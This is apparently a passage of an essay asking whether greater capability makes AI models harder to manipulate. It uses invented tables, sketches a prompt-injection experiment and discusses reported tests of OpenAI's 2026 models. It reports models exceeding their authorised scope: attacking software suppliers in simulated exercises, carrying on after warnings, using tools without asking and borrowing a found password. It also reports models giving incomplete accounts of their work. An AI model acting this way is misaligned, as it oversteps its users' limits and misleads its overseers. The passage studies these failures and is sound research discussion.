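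Developers who make a model more capable usually change other things at the same time. The companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on safety. Here are six invented models.

| Model | Capability score | Safety training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Little | 30% |
| B | 60 | Little | 30% |
| C | 80 | Little | 30% |
| D | 50 | Extensive | 10% |
| E | 70 | Extensive | 10% |
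| F | 90 | Extensive | 10% |

Across all six models, capability correlates with robustness at 0.29, about the same as researchers have found for attacks on real agents. But capability has no effect here, since A, B and C are equally easy to attack, as are D, E and F. The correlation appears only because the models with extensive safety training are slightly more capable on average. If weaker models got more safety training instead, a real benefit of capability might not show up in the correlation.

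GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the same problem in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so capability and measured robustness rose together. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links the improvement in robustness to new safety training. To find out how much capability contributed, a researcher would need to test a version of Astra without that training.

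Changing one thing about a single model is more informative. Zaremba and colleagues varied reasoning time and left the model itself unchanged, which is about as close as anyone can get to raising one mind's ability. But a model may use the extra time to work out harder steps or to check for tricks, and the success rate alone can't show which of these helped.

### A test with and without a warning

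The human theory predicts that, if models are like people, capability will help most against bias when someone tells the model what to disregard.

To test this, a researcher could take several sizes of one model family and train them all the same way after pretraining, so that safety training doesn't vary with capability. Each model would summarise documents, some containing a planted instruction. In half the runs, the researcher would tell the model in the prompt that a stranger wrote the document and that it should disregard any instructions inside. Hypothetical attack success rates illustrate the pattern the theory predicts.

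| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 30% |
| More capable model | 36% | 8% |

Without the warning, the two models are almost equally easy to attack. The warning lowers the attack success rate by 10 percentage points for the weaker model and by 28 points for the more capable one. If better reasoning were enough, the more capable model should also be much harder to attack than the weaker one without the warning.

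The researcher would have to check that each model could carry out the planted instruction. It would also help to ask each model whether a document contained such an instruction, to find out whether it can recognise attacks it otherwise obeys. The main comparison should use models that haven't had training against planted instructions, because that training acts as a permanent warning.

Zaremba and colleagues used arithmetic tasks that come close to half of this experiment. They told the models to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. In one version, the attacker filled the space with worked examples that all gave 42 as the answer. Longer reasoning helped the models resist, as the theory predicts for models that have been warned.

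However, Zaremba and colleagues mention no such warning in their description of the task with instructions planted in a web page, and extra reasoning helped there too. That counts against the prediction, unless the models had already learned to distrust instructions in web pages. The two tasks also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the warning's effect.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also seem to go against the prediction. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which models could attack software suppliers without permission. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some tests, Astra carried on after an explicit warning that anything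 not listed was out of scope.

Skill may explain part of the difference, because a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that the targets weren't real. But the most important difference is that nobody was trying to mislead it. According to Eastern Eye, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless. The human theory of noticing doesn't explain these cases, because Astra had noticed the problem.

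### Bostrom's claim about goals

The argument is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

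Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, so correlations between people's test scores provide little evidence about it. The claim also concerns what an agent wants, whereas the argument about bias concerns whether an agent meets standards it already accepts. The paperclip machine might be very hard to mislead, because following a stranger's instructions would usually mean making fewer paperclips. An assistant with excellent goals might still forward someone's emails to a thief because it thought the user had asked it to.

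Bostrom's idea of intelligence is also broader than an IQ score. He means something like skill at choosing the means to one's ends, which includes much of what Stanovich calls rationality. An agent highly intelligent in this sense would avoid any bias that seriously interfered with its goals. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis and still expect very intelligent machines to be hard to fool.

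### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable when reporting what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

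Here the model clearly became more capable without gaining the wanted disposition, and training may have contributed. The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Suppose an agent has to update a spreadsheet but lacks the password, then finds a colleague's in a shared folder. Training that rewards it for finishing could teach it to use that password. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

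OpenAI's planned remedy also fits the argument's conclusion. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the base model, look for the cause and use further training that rewards the correct behaviour. This suggests OpenAI doesn't expect greater capability to solve the problem.

But keeping within authorised scope is different from resisting manipulation. The agent that borrows a password does so without anyone tricking it. Another agent might never knowingly exceed its permissions, yet send a file to a stranger because a web page falsely claimed that the user had approved it. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports resistance to jailbreaks and respect for authorised scope separately. The GPT-6.1 case therefore supports the point that good dispositions don't come automatically with capability, but gives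 little support to premise 4.

OpenAI's next release bears more directly on manipulation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts in a test on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet in early tests it was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, which had improved on its predecessor in both capability and jailbreak resistance.

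thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. It describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, though the new model more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI responded to the weaker jailbreak resistance by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. That can prevent harm without making the model any better at noticing a trick, and it has a cost. Infobae reports that OpenAI's stricter limits also block some legitimate security research.

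OpenAI has also taken a precaution that doesn't depend on the model's disposition. According to Bloomberg, when the company resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, it first cut off their internet access.
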